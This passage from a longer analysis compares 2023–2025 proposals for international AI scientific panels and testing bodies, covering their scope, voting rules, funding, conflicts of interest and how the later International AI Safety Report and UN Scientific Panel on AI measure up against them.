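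A company could certainly benefit if a panel focused on future models instead of current harms. Rules against biased hiring software would affect products it sells now, while a discussion of what models might do in three years doesn't affect its business until it leads to a law. That is a good reason not to let companies decide a panel's scope.

But a motive for making a claim is not evidence that the claim is false. Yoshua Bengio, a university researcher, had signed the statement on extinction alongside the company heads. Mulgan and colleagues also took severe dangers seriously. They compared the possible consequences of an AI arms race with those of the nuclear arms race, and used a pathogen as the example for their incident database. They wanted the agenda to include catastrophic risks but not be limited to them. The letter's signatories also mentioned "managing future risks" as one of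 their aims.

The two sides therefore disagreed more about priorities than about facts, and a panel could satisfy both more fully than the argument in 2023 suggested. Most of the case for a narrow scope is about how to write a good report quickly, which does not limit an institution to one subject. The observatory's working groups could have published separately, with a team on biological and cyber risks reporting every few months and a team on labour markets every few years. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment published a related suggestion, in which one body would report annually on advanced AI and the UN would write broader reports every few years. Under either arrangement, frontier risks and other subjects would still compete for money and experts, and a founder who expected a catastrophe within three years would still want most of these resources to go to frontier risks.

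A panel can also set its scope by type of technology instead of type of danger. Bengio and colleagues assess general-purpose AI, so they cover fake videos as well as biological weapons, but not specialised systems such as the one that caused Rotterdam's trouble with welfare payments.

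## Two designs that gave AI companies a formal seat

The IPAIS proposal would have put people from the private sector on the panel, but it did not specify what they could decide there. Two other plans from autumn 2023 were more specific. The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience would have given large AI developers votes on international standards. A proposed consortium for testing AI models would also have included developers as members, though perhaps without a say in its decisions.

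### The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, proposed the Forum in September 2023. Eric Schmidt, SCSP's founder and chair, called for IPAIS a month later. SCSP's *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) describes the think tank as a private foundation and a subsidiary of another private foundation, the Schmidt Innovation Fund.

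SCSP proposed the Forum in *Generative AI* (2023), a report on how the United States could stay ahead of China. SCSP thanked the heads of its task force for bringing in "major frontier model companies" that helped inform the work. It did not name the companies or explain what they contributed. Under the plan, any of them with a large enough model would have gained a vote.

The Forum would have been a standard-setting body under the G20, the group of large economies. Its members would have agreed on rules instead of assessing research, and each country's regulators would have applied them at home. According to SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, the rules would have been non-binding "soft law" because a treaty stood little chance. They would have covered misuse by criminals and terrorists, serious harms to society such as discrimination by biased systems, and states' use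 of AI against one another, for example in influence operations.

SCSP's *Governance of Generative AI* urged the US government to work with the UK to make the Forum a central output of the Bletchley Park summit. The summit commissioned a scientific report instead.

Like Bremmer and Suleyman's stability board, the Forum drew on the design of the Financial Stability Board. Members' regulators would have reviewed one another's work, and a country that ignored the rules would have risked losing business and investment. The Financial Stability Board decides by consensus, but SCSP preferred weighted votes that kept governments dominant. Consensus would have let a single company in the Forum block a standard.

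#### The voting rules

The Forum's full members would have been the G20 countries, companies with a model above a computing threshold, and any other state that was home to such a company. SCSP would have based the threshold on the number of operations used to train a model, but it gave no figure. Its example of a state that might qualify was the United Arab Emirates, where developers had released Falcon 40B that May. SCSP also wanted China to join, partly to keep it from gathering other countries around rival rules. Academics and civil society groups would have taken part only through advisory committees.

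Each qualifying company would have had a voting representative. States would have held twice as many votes in total as the companies. Every state would have had at least one vote, and its share would have risen with the number of qualifying companies it hosted.

These rules can conflict. Assume the following:

- Ten companies qualify and have one vote each. Six are American, two are Chinese, one is French and one is from the Emirates.
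- Twenty states belong: the nineteen countries in the G20 and the Emirates. The example leaves out the regional unions that are also G20 members.

The companies have 10 votes, and the 20 states share 20. Because every state is guaranteed at least one vote, each gets exactly one, however many companies it hosts. The United States therefore has no more votes than Argentina. If the split depended only on the number of companies, the United States would get 12 votes, China four, France and the Emirates two each, and the other sixteen states none.

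The Forum could have avoided this by giving each state one vote for each of its companies, or one vote if it had none. The states would then have 26 votes in total, and each company's vote would have to count as 1.3 to keep the ratio at two to one. The table shows each voter's rounded share of the total under the three readings.

| Voter | No minimum | Minimum, 20 state votes | Minimum, 26 state votes |
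|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 40% | 3% | 15% |
| China | 13% | 3% | 5% |
| France and the Emirates, each | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| Sixteen other states, together | 0% | 53% | 41% |
| Ten companies, together | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The minimum, though proposed in a report about American leadership, would reduce the United States' share of the votes the most and increase that of states without a company the most. Without it, the US government and the six American companies would together hold 60% of the votes, enough to win any simple majority alone. With it, they would hold 23% or 35%.

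The conflict would ease as more companies qualified. With forty companies, the states would share 80 votes, and the minimum would use up only 20 of them. The conflict would worsen if only the seven American companies that made voluntary pledges at the White House in July 2023 qualified. The Emirates would no longer qualify, and the nineteen remaining states would have only 14 votes among them. The choice of computing threshold would therefore also have determined how much power the United States had over everyone else.

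Governments could have outvoted the companies only when they agreed with one another. Suppose the Forum decided by simple majority and each state and company had one vote. Ten companies voting together could pass a standard with the support of six of the twenty states, while sixteen states would have to support a standard that the companies opposed. Rival companies might well vote together on a rule that would burden them all, such as compulsory disclosure of test results.

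SCSP justified the companies' votes by pointing out that private companies were driving the technology. The companies might also have followed voluntary standards more readily if they had helped write them. But they could have given evidence and commented on drafts without voting. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, an essay from the National University of Singapore, argues that a market dominated by a few firms "cannot define the public interest on behalf of everyone else".

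The G20 has since left rule-making to individual governments. The G20's *Chair's Statement* (2025), from a meeting of its AI task force in Cape Town, affirmed jurisdictions' right to regulate AI themselves, in accordance with international law. In an August 2026 letter (summarized in FSB, 2026), Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned G20 finance ministers and central bankers about frontier models, particularly their effect on cyber risk, and called on authorities to support the models' safe release.

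### Governments, companies or philanthropists as funders

SCSP wanted governments to provide most of the Forum's money, with each government's share based on its votes. Companies would have paid a minority share, based on their market value. SCSP wanted to limit private funding because if people thought it had led to corporate capture, that would "undercut the entire initiative".

The same reasoning counts against giving companies a third of the votes, which is a more direct influence on a standard than a minority share of the secretariat's budget. The rule for dividing the companies' share of the budget was more careful, because a company could not have bought more votes by paying more. A company worth $2 trillion would have paid twenty times as much as one worth $100 billion, but each would have had one vote.

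SCSP tied governments' payments to their votes, which makes an institution dependent on its largest members. In the example without a minimum, the United States would have provided 60% of all government contributions to the Forum. With one vote per state, Argentina would have had to pay as much as the United States.

A year later, *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) proposed that philanthropists pay instead. David Evan Harris was a former research manager at Meta, and Anamitra Deb worked at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published their plan. They wanted one or more donors to give tens of millions of dollars for an institution with 50 to 60 full-time experts, who would help governments write compatible AI laws and design a trial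 licensing system. The United Nations could take over the institution within three years.

Their main argument was that governments could take years to agree on funding, while a foundation can decide quickly and accept the risk of failure. Their chief precedent was Ted Turner's gift of $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in dues. They also pointed to the World Health Organization, which received $531 million from the Gates Foundation in 2018–2019, about 9% of its budget. Only the US government gave more, at $893 million, or about 15%.

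The Gates example also shows the danger of philanthropic funding, because few governments contribute enough to match one foundation's influence. Harris and Deb admitted that philanthropic wealth is "never apolitical" and wanted checks on the donors' power. They suggested an arrangement similar to the UN's, whose officials help control how it spends money from Turner's foundation. But they did not propose excluding donors with investments in AI. Much philanthropic money comes from technology fortunes, so a body could refuse AI companies' money and still depend on a donor who owns shares in them. SCSP belonged to a foundation linked to Schmidt, an investor in Anthropic and Inflection.

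Company funding creates the most obvious conflict of interest, but a levy on all companies is safer than donations. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposed organisations, describes a plan by the AI researcher Rumman Chowdhury in which every company that creates or uses generative AI would pay unrestricted funds to a global body. That body could order changes to a model or stop its use. If the payments were compulsory, no company could punish the body for an unwelcome decision by withholding its money. The Forum lacked this protection because its rules were voluntary and a company could have left.

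Independence therefore depends at least as much on the terms of payment as on who pays. Fixed contributions from many governments would protect a body's independence better than a large gift from one philanthropist, and a compulsory levy on companies might too. Philanthropic money makes most sense for starting an institution, as Harris and Deb intended, provided someone else has agreed to fund it afterwards. Their plan left that agreement to future negotiations with the UN.

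### A consortium to test AI models

In October 2023, fifteen researchers proposed a body that would arrange new tests of AI models, which neither the IPCC nor SCSP's Forum was meant to do. It would coordinate developers, outside evaluators and regulators, and develop standards from the test results (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*).

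The consortium would have tested for "societal-scale" risks, meaning threats to large systems such as finance and supply chains, or to nations and other large groups. The term covers some existing harms, such as widespread discrimination, as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It excludes ordinary accidents with self-driving cars because their effects would be too limited. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors complained that the outside evaluators working with leading developers appeared to study only extreme dangers. A consortium could have assigned someone to neglected subjects, such as the concentration of economic and political power.

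A test would have gone through these steps:

1. A developer applies to the consortium before training a model.
2. The consortium decides, mainly from the computing power involved, whether the model is at the frontier or is a "fringe" system, one that is advanced but behind the frontier.
3. Evaluators test the model. Both kinds get rigorous tests for known dangers. During the training of a frontier model, evaluators also keep searching for new ones through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system behave dangerously.
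4. Each evaluator writes a report recommending approval or rejection.
5. If evaluators find a new danger, the consortium alerts other evaluators and developers, updates its standards and may coordinate a pause.

The distinction between frontier and fringe models would have reserved the best evaluators for the least understood ones. The dividing line would have moved as the technology advanced, so a model such as GPT-4, at the frontier in 2023, would later have counted as fringe.

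#### Guarding against developers' influence

A developer that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one, so stricter evaluators must relax their standards or lose business. Gruetzemacher and colleagues called this a race to the bottom and suggested that the consortium assign the evaluators itself.

They also proposed that expert panels without conflicts of interest award a limited number of certificates for each type of risk. The consortium would set the prices of frontier tests, so that evaluators could not compete by offering cheaper, shallower work and would have a reason to cover every important risk. Setting prices this way might have required an exemption from US antitrust law. The consortium might also have hidden evaluators' identities from developers, so that evaluators would not fear losing future work after rejecting a model. The researchers doubted that this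 was realistic, because people in this small field often know one another.

They were less sure about membership. One option was to let organisations with a real or perceived conflict of interest join as passive members, while those without one made decisions and wrote standards. Developers would have had a seat but no vote, unlike in SCSP's Forum. Evaluators have interests too, since they would earn money from the tests the consortium required. One of the fifteen authors worked at Apollo Research, which the paper lists as an existing evaluator.

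The paper shows how hard such ties are to spot. It calls RAND the only established outside evaluator with a strong record of objective and robust research, and says the others had strong ties to AI laboratories. But RAND's head, Jason Matheny, was a trustee of Anthropic at the time. His role doesn't show that RAND's tests were biased, but a consortium would have had to ask evaluators about both their clients and their directors' other posts.

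These safeguards would have solved part of the selection problem that IPAIS left open, because a company could not have quietly withheld the worst results from tests that outsiders had run and reported. But the company would still have controlled access to the model, and Google DeepMind researchers had argued that developers were best placed to test capabilities themselves. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors replied that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects secret and heavily protected nuclear sites, so sensitive technology was no reason to keep outsiders away.

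The researchers left the funding open. Developers could pay fees to the evaluators. Government subsidies were another option, but the researchers feared that governments might threaten to cut them to influence decisions. They were more hopeful about CERN's model, in which member states pay according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Large contributors to CERN have tried to gain more influence and have mostly failed. SCSP's rule for governments, by contrast, linked votes to payments.

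The consortium could also have become a lobbying group if developers or evaluators gained too much power. The researchers hoped to reduce this risk with a governing body of policymakers, academics and other experts. The consortium would have needed governments to make its tests compulsory. The researchers suggested that, without wide support, it could begin with a small trial involving some evaluators and at least one willing developer. The trial could show whether the procedure worked, but developers with the most to hide would have been the least likely to volunteer.

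## The 2024 Carnegie and Oxford paper and the case for involving governments

Most of the 2023 designs gave the whole job of assessing AI to one institution. In August 2024, ten months after it published the IPAIS proposal, the Carnegie Endowment released a paper arguing that no single institution could do that job. Hadrien Pouget of Carnegie and Claire Dennis of the Centre for the Governance of AI led the group of 24 authors, who did not all agree with every point. They drew on a July workshop held by Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford initiative, had also co-written the 2023 proposal for a Commission on Frontier AI. One of the 24 worked at the non-profit research lab of Cohere, an AI company, but none ran an AI company.

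### Why one body could not do everything

Pouget and colleagues started from the ideal of a panel that would publish a rigorous report at least once a year, cover every important AI topic, use current data and contributors from all over the world, and win governments' acceptance. They thought each aim was difficult and achieving all of them together nearly impossible, because pursuing one usually means giving up some of another.

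A report limited to the most advanced systems could lose the support of poorer countries, and also of China and France, which want their AI industries to grow. Without their support, its findings may have little effect. Britain and the United States, however, might object that a broader report diluted the discussion of risk. The IPAIS proposal called for both a narrow scope and broad international support, but did not mention that the narrow scope might reduce that support.

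Rigour and speed also conflict. The newest material is often unreviewed or comes from companies, so a panel that uses it must verify it independently. The panel may also have to work with sources in many languages and formats, and repeat the work every year.

The hardest conflict is between scientific independence and political acceptance. Officials who help draft a report are more likely to accept it, but they slow the work and may soften the findings. Pouget and colleagues saw the greatest danger where the science is uncertain, such as in estimates of how likely a future scenario is, and an assessment of frontier AI consists largely of such estimates.

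These judgements come from a workshop and from the history of other panels, and nobody has tested them on AI. More money would ease some of the conflicts, since a panel could hire more writers, translators and reviewers. It would not resolve the conflict over independence, because a text that governments must approve is not independent of them.

### Two reports

Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports from separate organisations. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, which scientists and governments would write together, as they do for the IPCC. It would cover benefits as well as risks, perhaps through working groups, so that every country found something useful in it. Pouget and colleagues also valued the negotiation itself, because the officials involved would go on to make policy at home and in other international bodies.

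Pouget and colleagues admitted that this might be too ambitious, because later bodies had not matched the IPCC's influence and the IPCC itself had become more politicised. They also considered a lighter model, the UN's scientific committee on atomic radiation. Governments give that committee data, request reports and comment on drafts, but do not approve the text. They thought this arrangement worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee does not address economic benefits or safety standards. The committee also has only 31 member countries. AI changes fast and has large economic and military stakes, so they expected governments to want more of a say.

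The other report would cover only advanced AI and appear at least once a year. Independent academics from several countries would control the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions but do little more. The report would continue Yoshua Bengio's, with a permanent host, long-term funding and more countries involved. Its writers could approach companies, assess unreviewed research and discuss forecasts that government delegates would dispute.

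The yearly report is close to the one proposed for IPAIS, but academics would lead it, and a UN report alongside it would engage governments. IPAIS would have had to win political acceptance by itself. Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option if only one process were possible.

### Three possible hosts

The yearly report needed a host with the right expertise and contacts. The host also had to be independent of any one group, able to withstand political and commercial disputes, and acceptable to many countries, including all the leading developers of AI. Pouget and colleagues rated three candidates and called the ratings initial indications.

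| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The safety institutes are government bodies that study advanced models. The British and American institutes had hired leading technical experts, and the British one had already supported Bengio's report. But the institutes were new, and only ten countries and the EU had committed to creating one. These governments were on good terms, so a damaging dispute was unlikely, but China was not among them.

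The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, had long published yearly expert reports. It was also testing a way for AI companies to report their compliance with a voluntary G7 code. All its members must agree on its decisions, and they had begun to differ over advanced AI. China was a partner but not a member.

The International Science Council could offer wide membership and independence from governments. But it usually raises money project by project, so a funder could gain influence over a report. Companies might also take it less seriously than a government body. IPAIS would probably have had similar strengths and weaknesses, as a new organisation outside government with no steady income.

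Pouget and colleagues wanted the yearly report, whoever hosted it, to inform the UN's work without depending on the UN. The UN could sign an agreement formally requesting the report each year. The UN and the host organisation could attend each other's meetings as observers, hold joint events and share advisers or staff. But the yearly report should not have to wait for a UN decision before publication or change its findings to match the UN's. The UN should not use the yearly report as its only source on advanced AI, because countries that had no part in it might then reject the UN's own report as well.

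The links could also be informal. In 2006 the UK government published the Stern Review, a report it had commissioned on the economics of climate change. The UN drew on it even though no international body had approved it. This slightly weakens the case for involving governments, since it shows that a good enough report can be used internationally without such approval.

### Why governments might act on what they have approved

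Suleyman and colleagues wanted IPAIS to inform national decisions and international coordination while staying out of politics. The main argument against their proposal is that governments are more likely to act on findings they helped to approve. If IPAIS had reported in 2024 that a new model could help a novice build a biological weapon, a minister who did not want to regulate could have dismissed the finding as the opinion of a private panel founded partly by company executives. That would have been harder if the minister's own officials had approved the finding.

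Kevin Frazier, an American law professor, recounts in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) that when the IPCC was being founded, US officials were reluctant to leave authority over climate science to a body made up mainly of scientists, such as the World Meteorological Organization. A panel governed by scientists alone proved unworkable. Frazier expects governments to react the same way to AI and warns that leaving them out may give them more reasons to refuse to act.

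Government approval also helps in negotiations. According to a 2025 working paper from SWP, a German research institute, delegates at UN climate talks usually do not question the account of the science that governments have approved in an IPCC summary. They can argue about emissions cuts without first debating the science again.

The International Science Council's Antarctic committee shows what can happen when scientists do not negotiate their findings with governments. The committee works mainly through scientists. Its results on climate change have been robust, according to Pouget and colleagues, but countries have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002. Pouget argued more generally in *The Science of AI Is Too Important* that on global issues scientific independence is "often a recipe for political irrelevance".

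Approval doesn't guarantee influence, however. Governments approve the summaries of the biodiversity panel, IPBES, yet a 2019 review suggested that it needed to do more to feed its work into policy. The delegates who approve a text also don't necessarily pass its message on. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports that members of the British parliament underestimated how soon global emissions must peak, which is one of the IPCC's central messages. The British government had taken part in approving the IPCC's summaries.

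### Delay, dilution and politicisation

The case against involving governments also draws on the IPCC. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* retells the climate scientist Michael Mann's account of the 1995 report. Scientists spent two days arguing with delegates from major oil-exporting countries over whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable". They settled on "discernible", which means only that the influence is large enough to detect.

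In 2013 the dispute was about the carbon budget, the idea that warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a limit on that total. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. Critics complained that a single figure ignored greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide. According to *Changing climate change*, this was reportedly the last part of the summary that delegates approved. The scientists who wrote the underlying chapter had heard about the objections in advance and prepared for them.

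In both cases governments caused delay but did not remove the central finding. The scientists had strong evidence, and Bommasani notes that IPCC authors can veto a change that misrepresents the science. Scientists writing an AI report would often have weaker evidence. If they wrote that a model "substantially" helps people attack computer networks, the developer's home government could press for "somewhat", and the scientists might have no measurement to settle the matter.

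Even without governments involved, IPAIS's scientists could have watered down their warnings to reach a consensus. Bommasani also reports the criticism that the search for consensus leads IPCC authors to favour expected outcomes, on which they can agree, and to play down extreme ones. IPAIS was meant to build a consensus too, and AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) later looked for a way to involve governments without giving each one a veto. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, they suggested that the UN General Assembly elect a council of 40 states. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, with no current ties to industry or government, would write a report each year. Any state on the council could record its dissent in a footnote, but the council would need a two-thirds majority to change the text, or to approve the report if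 it could not reach consensus.

If all 40 states voted, a change would need the support of 27, so a single oil exporter or country with a large AI company could not delay a sentence for two days. But 27 states could overrule the experts, who would lack the veto that IPCC authors have, and 14 states could block the whole report.

The UN did not adopt this council for the panel it created in August 2025. Tony Oweke, who had negotiated for developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that those countries wanted governments to have a modest channel for guiding the panel. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. The independence that IPAIS promised would therefore have appealed least to developing countries, whose support it was most likely to lack.

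### Jessica Melugin's reply to Schmidt

Eric Schmidt repeated his call for an AI version of the IPCC at an Axios (2023) event in Washington on 28 November 2023. Two researchers at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected. James Broughel said in the institute's *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence* that bodies like the IPCC encourage groupthink and marginalise sceptics. Jessica Melugin, who directed the institute's technology centre, replied to Schmidt at greater length in a Fox News opinion article on 11 December.

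Melugin argued that the IPCC was a bad model because it lets political representatives shape its final reports. That objection does not apply to IPAIS, because Mustafa Suleyman and Schmidt gave governments no vote. It is also only partly true of the IPCC. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes the IPCC's process as scientifically independent except at the final stage.

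She also doubted that China or the EU would treat American companies impartially if they had seats on an advisory body. She wrote that China was racing the United States for leadership in AI, and that its new permits for coal plants suggested it would put its own interests first. The EU had fined Google $2.7 billion in 2017 and $5.1 billion in 2018, Amazon $888 million in 2021 and Meta $1.3 billion in 2023. The fines show that the EU enforces its laws against American companies, but not that a European scientist would misreport what a model can do.

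IPAIS would have given seats to experts, not governments, so this objection only partly applies. A government can still put pressure on a scientist who works at one of its universities or laboratories. Suleyman and colleagues wanted members from around the world but suggested no protection against such pressure. Under the IPCC's system, other countries can at least see which government is asking for a change.

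Some of Melugin's other complaints apply more strongly to IPAIS than to the IPCC. She accused the IPCC of choosing authors opaquely, including too narrow a range of views, tolerating intellectual conflicts of interest and reviewing its drafts badly. The last charge has some basis, since the IPCC's 2007 report wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years. But the IPCC had procedures, which it later changed, while the IPAIS proposal had no rules on selection, conflicts of interest or review.

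Melugin's charge of alarmism is harder to judge. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* also calls the IPCC's message increasingly alarmist, but Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation, that political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic. In the 1995 dispute, delegates wanted weaker language than the scientists did. If that is typical, removing governments would make a panel's warnings stronger, so someone who shares Melugin's worry should prefer to keep governments involved.

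Finally, Melugin argued that no small group can gather all the knowledge held by engineers, users and entrepreneurs, and that markets cope with change better than planners do. This is a fair warning about any panel's forecasts, whether or not governments take part. It is a weaker argument against having a panel, because IPAIS would not have planned or regulated anything. Governments were going to make decisions about AI anyway, and Melugin accepted that lawmakers would benefit from understanding the industry better.

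### A panel or a shared laboratory

Frazier shared some of Melugin's doubts about early regulation but supported an international body. He wanted research to come before rules, as it does in car safety. American insurers fund an institute that studies accidents and designs crash tests. Regulators use the results to update their standards, and later cars face harder tests. Meta helped fund the series in which Frazier's paper appeared but had no part in choosing topics or editing papers.

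Frazier compared two models for the research body, the IPCC and CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN began after the Second World War with a small group of neighbouring countries that had similar aims and pooled their money. Several of them closed national laboratories and sent the staff and resources to CERN. Its founding convention rules out military work. Frazier did not expect governments to do the same for AI, which has obvious commercial and military uses. The United States was already restricting China's access to advanced chips, and even close allies had trouble sharing sensitive research.

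A panel would require much less from countries than a shared laboratory, since none would have to hand over its chips or data. Frazier concluded that a panel was more feasible.

Frazier expected an AI panel to cost more than Suleyman and Schmidt had promised. Some of the IPCC's volunteer authors have called the work "intense, stressful, and unsustainable", although their reports are years apart. AI experts would have to report far more often and have many well-paid alternatives, so he expected the panel to need money to recruit and keep them. He also thought governments would be less willing to accept unequal representation than they had been in 1990, when the IPCC's first report had roughly 100 authors, fewer than 20 of them representing the Global South. An AI panel might have to pay for regional research centres to train experts in countries that had few.

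The comparison shows that a panel is easier to create than a laboratory, but it doesn't show that a panel would do the work Frazier wanted. The insurers' institute in his example crashes real cars to produce new data. A panel modelled on the IPCC would only summarise tests that others had chosen to run and publish. It would need outside testers, such as the safety institutes, to complete his cycle of research and regulation.

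### A research conference as the source of consensus

In 2025 Bommasani proposed leaving the work to an existing institution, NeurIPS, a leading annual AI conference that drew more than 16,000 people in person in 2024 and over 25,000 paper submissions in 2025. He distinguished between producing evidence, summarising it and getting experts to agree on what it means. He thought Bengio's report summarised the evidence well, but that nobody was organising the search for agreement.

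He suggested three inexpensive trials. A standing group could work on disputed questions all year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track could invite papers that compare conflicting evidence or survey experts' views. The conference could also hold debates and poll researchers before and after to see how much they agreed.

Bommasani did not expect researchers to agree on whether AI should be regulated. He chose narrower questions that lawmakers cannot answer without technical help. One is which model tests count as "state of the art", a question EU rules leave open. Another is whether a law should use computing power to decide which models it covers, as a US executive order did with its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

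NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, and many company employees attend the conference and some help lead it. Bommasani thought NeurIPS could manage the industry's influence much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review, but that seems too hopeful. A rule can stop reviewers from judging a colleague's paper, but in a poll on computing thresholds, many of the voters might work for companies that the threshold would affect.

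His plan also gives governments no role, although he attributes the IPCC's credibility partly to governments nominating experts and setting the scope of reports. Politicians could therefore ignore a finding from NeurIPS just as they could ignore one from IPAIS. Bommasani answered that a body such as Bengio's could include the conference's conclusions in its own report, which would at least put them in a document that governments had commissioned.

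## How the two bodies set up since compare with the 2023 designs

IPAIS does not seem to have got beyond the proposal. When Pouget and colleagues rated three possible hosts for a yearly report in 2024, IPAIS was not among them, although Carnegie had published both their paper and the IPAIS proposal. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* calls that panel the first global scientific body on AI, which would be odd if IPAIS were operating. A small group could have met without publishing anything, but a panel meant to report regularly to governments would have left some trace.

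The UN Scientific Panel on AI and the group that writes the International AI Safety Report now do much of what the seven authors had in mind.

### The International AI Safety Report

The first body is a team of writers chaired by Yoshua Bengio, with a secretariat. It published its first full report in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second report, and just over 30 of them wrote it.

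Governments have an advisory role. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States, home to most of the leading developers. The advisers gave "technical feedback only". The writers had to consider an adviser's objection to a sentence but could keep the sentence. An IPCC delegate who objected to a sentence could have held up the approval of the summary.

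The writing team had full discretion over the content, and the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility" for the report. This makes decisions quick but leaves the report heavily dependent on one person. The secretariat does little to offset that dependence, since nine of its 14 members come from the UK government's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

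#### What the company reviewers did

Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as firms not known for frontier models, such as Deloitte. About 30 civil society organisations also sent comments. All of them saw a consolidated draft, after outside specialists had commented on earlier ones, and the writers used their suggestions "where appropriate". None of the writers lists a job at a company that develops frontier models, though one works at Apollo Research, which tests them.

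Companies therefore have a smaller role than they would have had under IPAIS, which could have included private-sector experts as members. But reviewing a draft still gives a company some influence. The IPCC publishes review comments and the answers to them. The report's account of its process includes no such step, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company persuaded the writers to soften a passage about its own model.

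The writers also depend on what companies have already disclosed, because the report synthesises existing research. Reviewers with private information can correct any error in a draft, but they gain only from correcting those that overstate the danger. Suppose a draft says that a certain model gives novices little help with a dangerous experiment, but the developer has an unpublished test showing that it gives a lot. The developer can let the sentence stand. If the draft had overstated the danger instead, the developer would have had good reason to produce the test.

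### The UN Scientific Panel on AI

The UN General Assembly created the panel by consensus on 26 August 2025, after governments committed to one in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Negotiators widely agreed that large technology companies should not influence the panel, but they could not settle detailed working rules and left it to write its own.

The UN filled the seats through an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General picked 40 candidates, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve three years, and no country may have more than two members. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes the position as unpaid. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist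 who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

IPAIS had no such procedure. Under the UN's version, governments can influence who writes the reports but have no say over the text. The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and its secretariat may not direct the scientific work. Three people from the United Nations University help with drafting and answer to the panel on matters of substance.

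#### Members and their employers

Four of the forty have their main jobs at large US technology companies, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* gives their posts:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
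- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford.

Four is a conservative count of the members with business interests in AI. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that has developed its own AI models. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs a research laboratory. Several of the academics have also started companies.

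States can have interests at stake too. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained from the vote on the members. Its representative had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated because he thought the expert's close links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a state-owned bank, might be a conflict of interest. Ukraine could object publicly because the appointments went to a vote, which the IPAIS proposal did not provide for.

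All forty serve in a personal capacity. Under UN rules, each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. This rules out taking orders from an employer, but a member paid by Meta, for example, still has a reason to care how a report describes Meta's models. To address this, the panel requires members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

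#### The preliminary report

The UN panel published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, on 1 July 2026, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse in full.

Its scope is far wider than IPAIS's. It covers health, education, farming, jobs, the environment, human rights and child safety as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. One passage describes a machine translation system that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A panel restricted to frontier safety would probably have ignored that error, though it could kill a patient.

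However, the panel is not allowed to study military uses of AI. It interprets this as excluding even the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that it involves the military domain. The IPAIS text had no such exclusion.

The members also listed questions they could not yet answer with confidence. They could not tell whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to economy-wide growth. They found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood. Such a list helps a government judge how far to trust the rest of the report, and is closer to the IPCC's treatment of uncertainty than anything in the IPAIS proposal.

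The panel has to be policy-relevant without prescribing policy, but in places it comes close to prescribing it. It calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". An article in Tech Policy Press criticises another of its ideas, a Global AI Fund that the UN would help to run, and doubts that extra data centres give a country much control if it still depends on foreign chips, cloud services and models. The panel's experts may be right to see promise in new UN institutions, but readers will wonder how independent that judgement is, because the UN appointed them.

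#### Donors, declarations and critics

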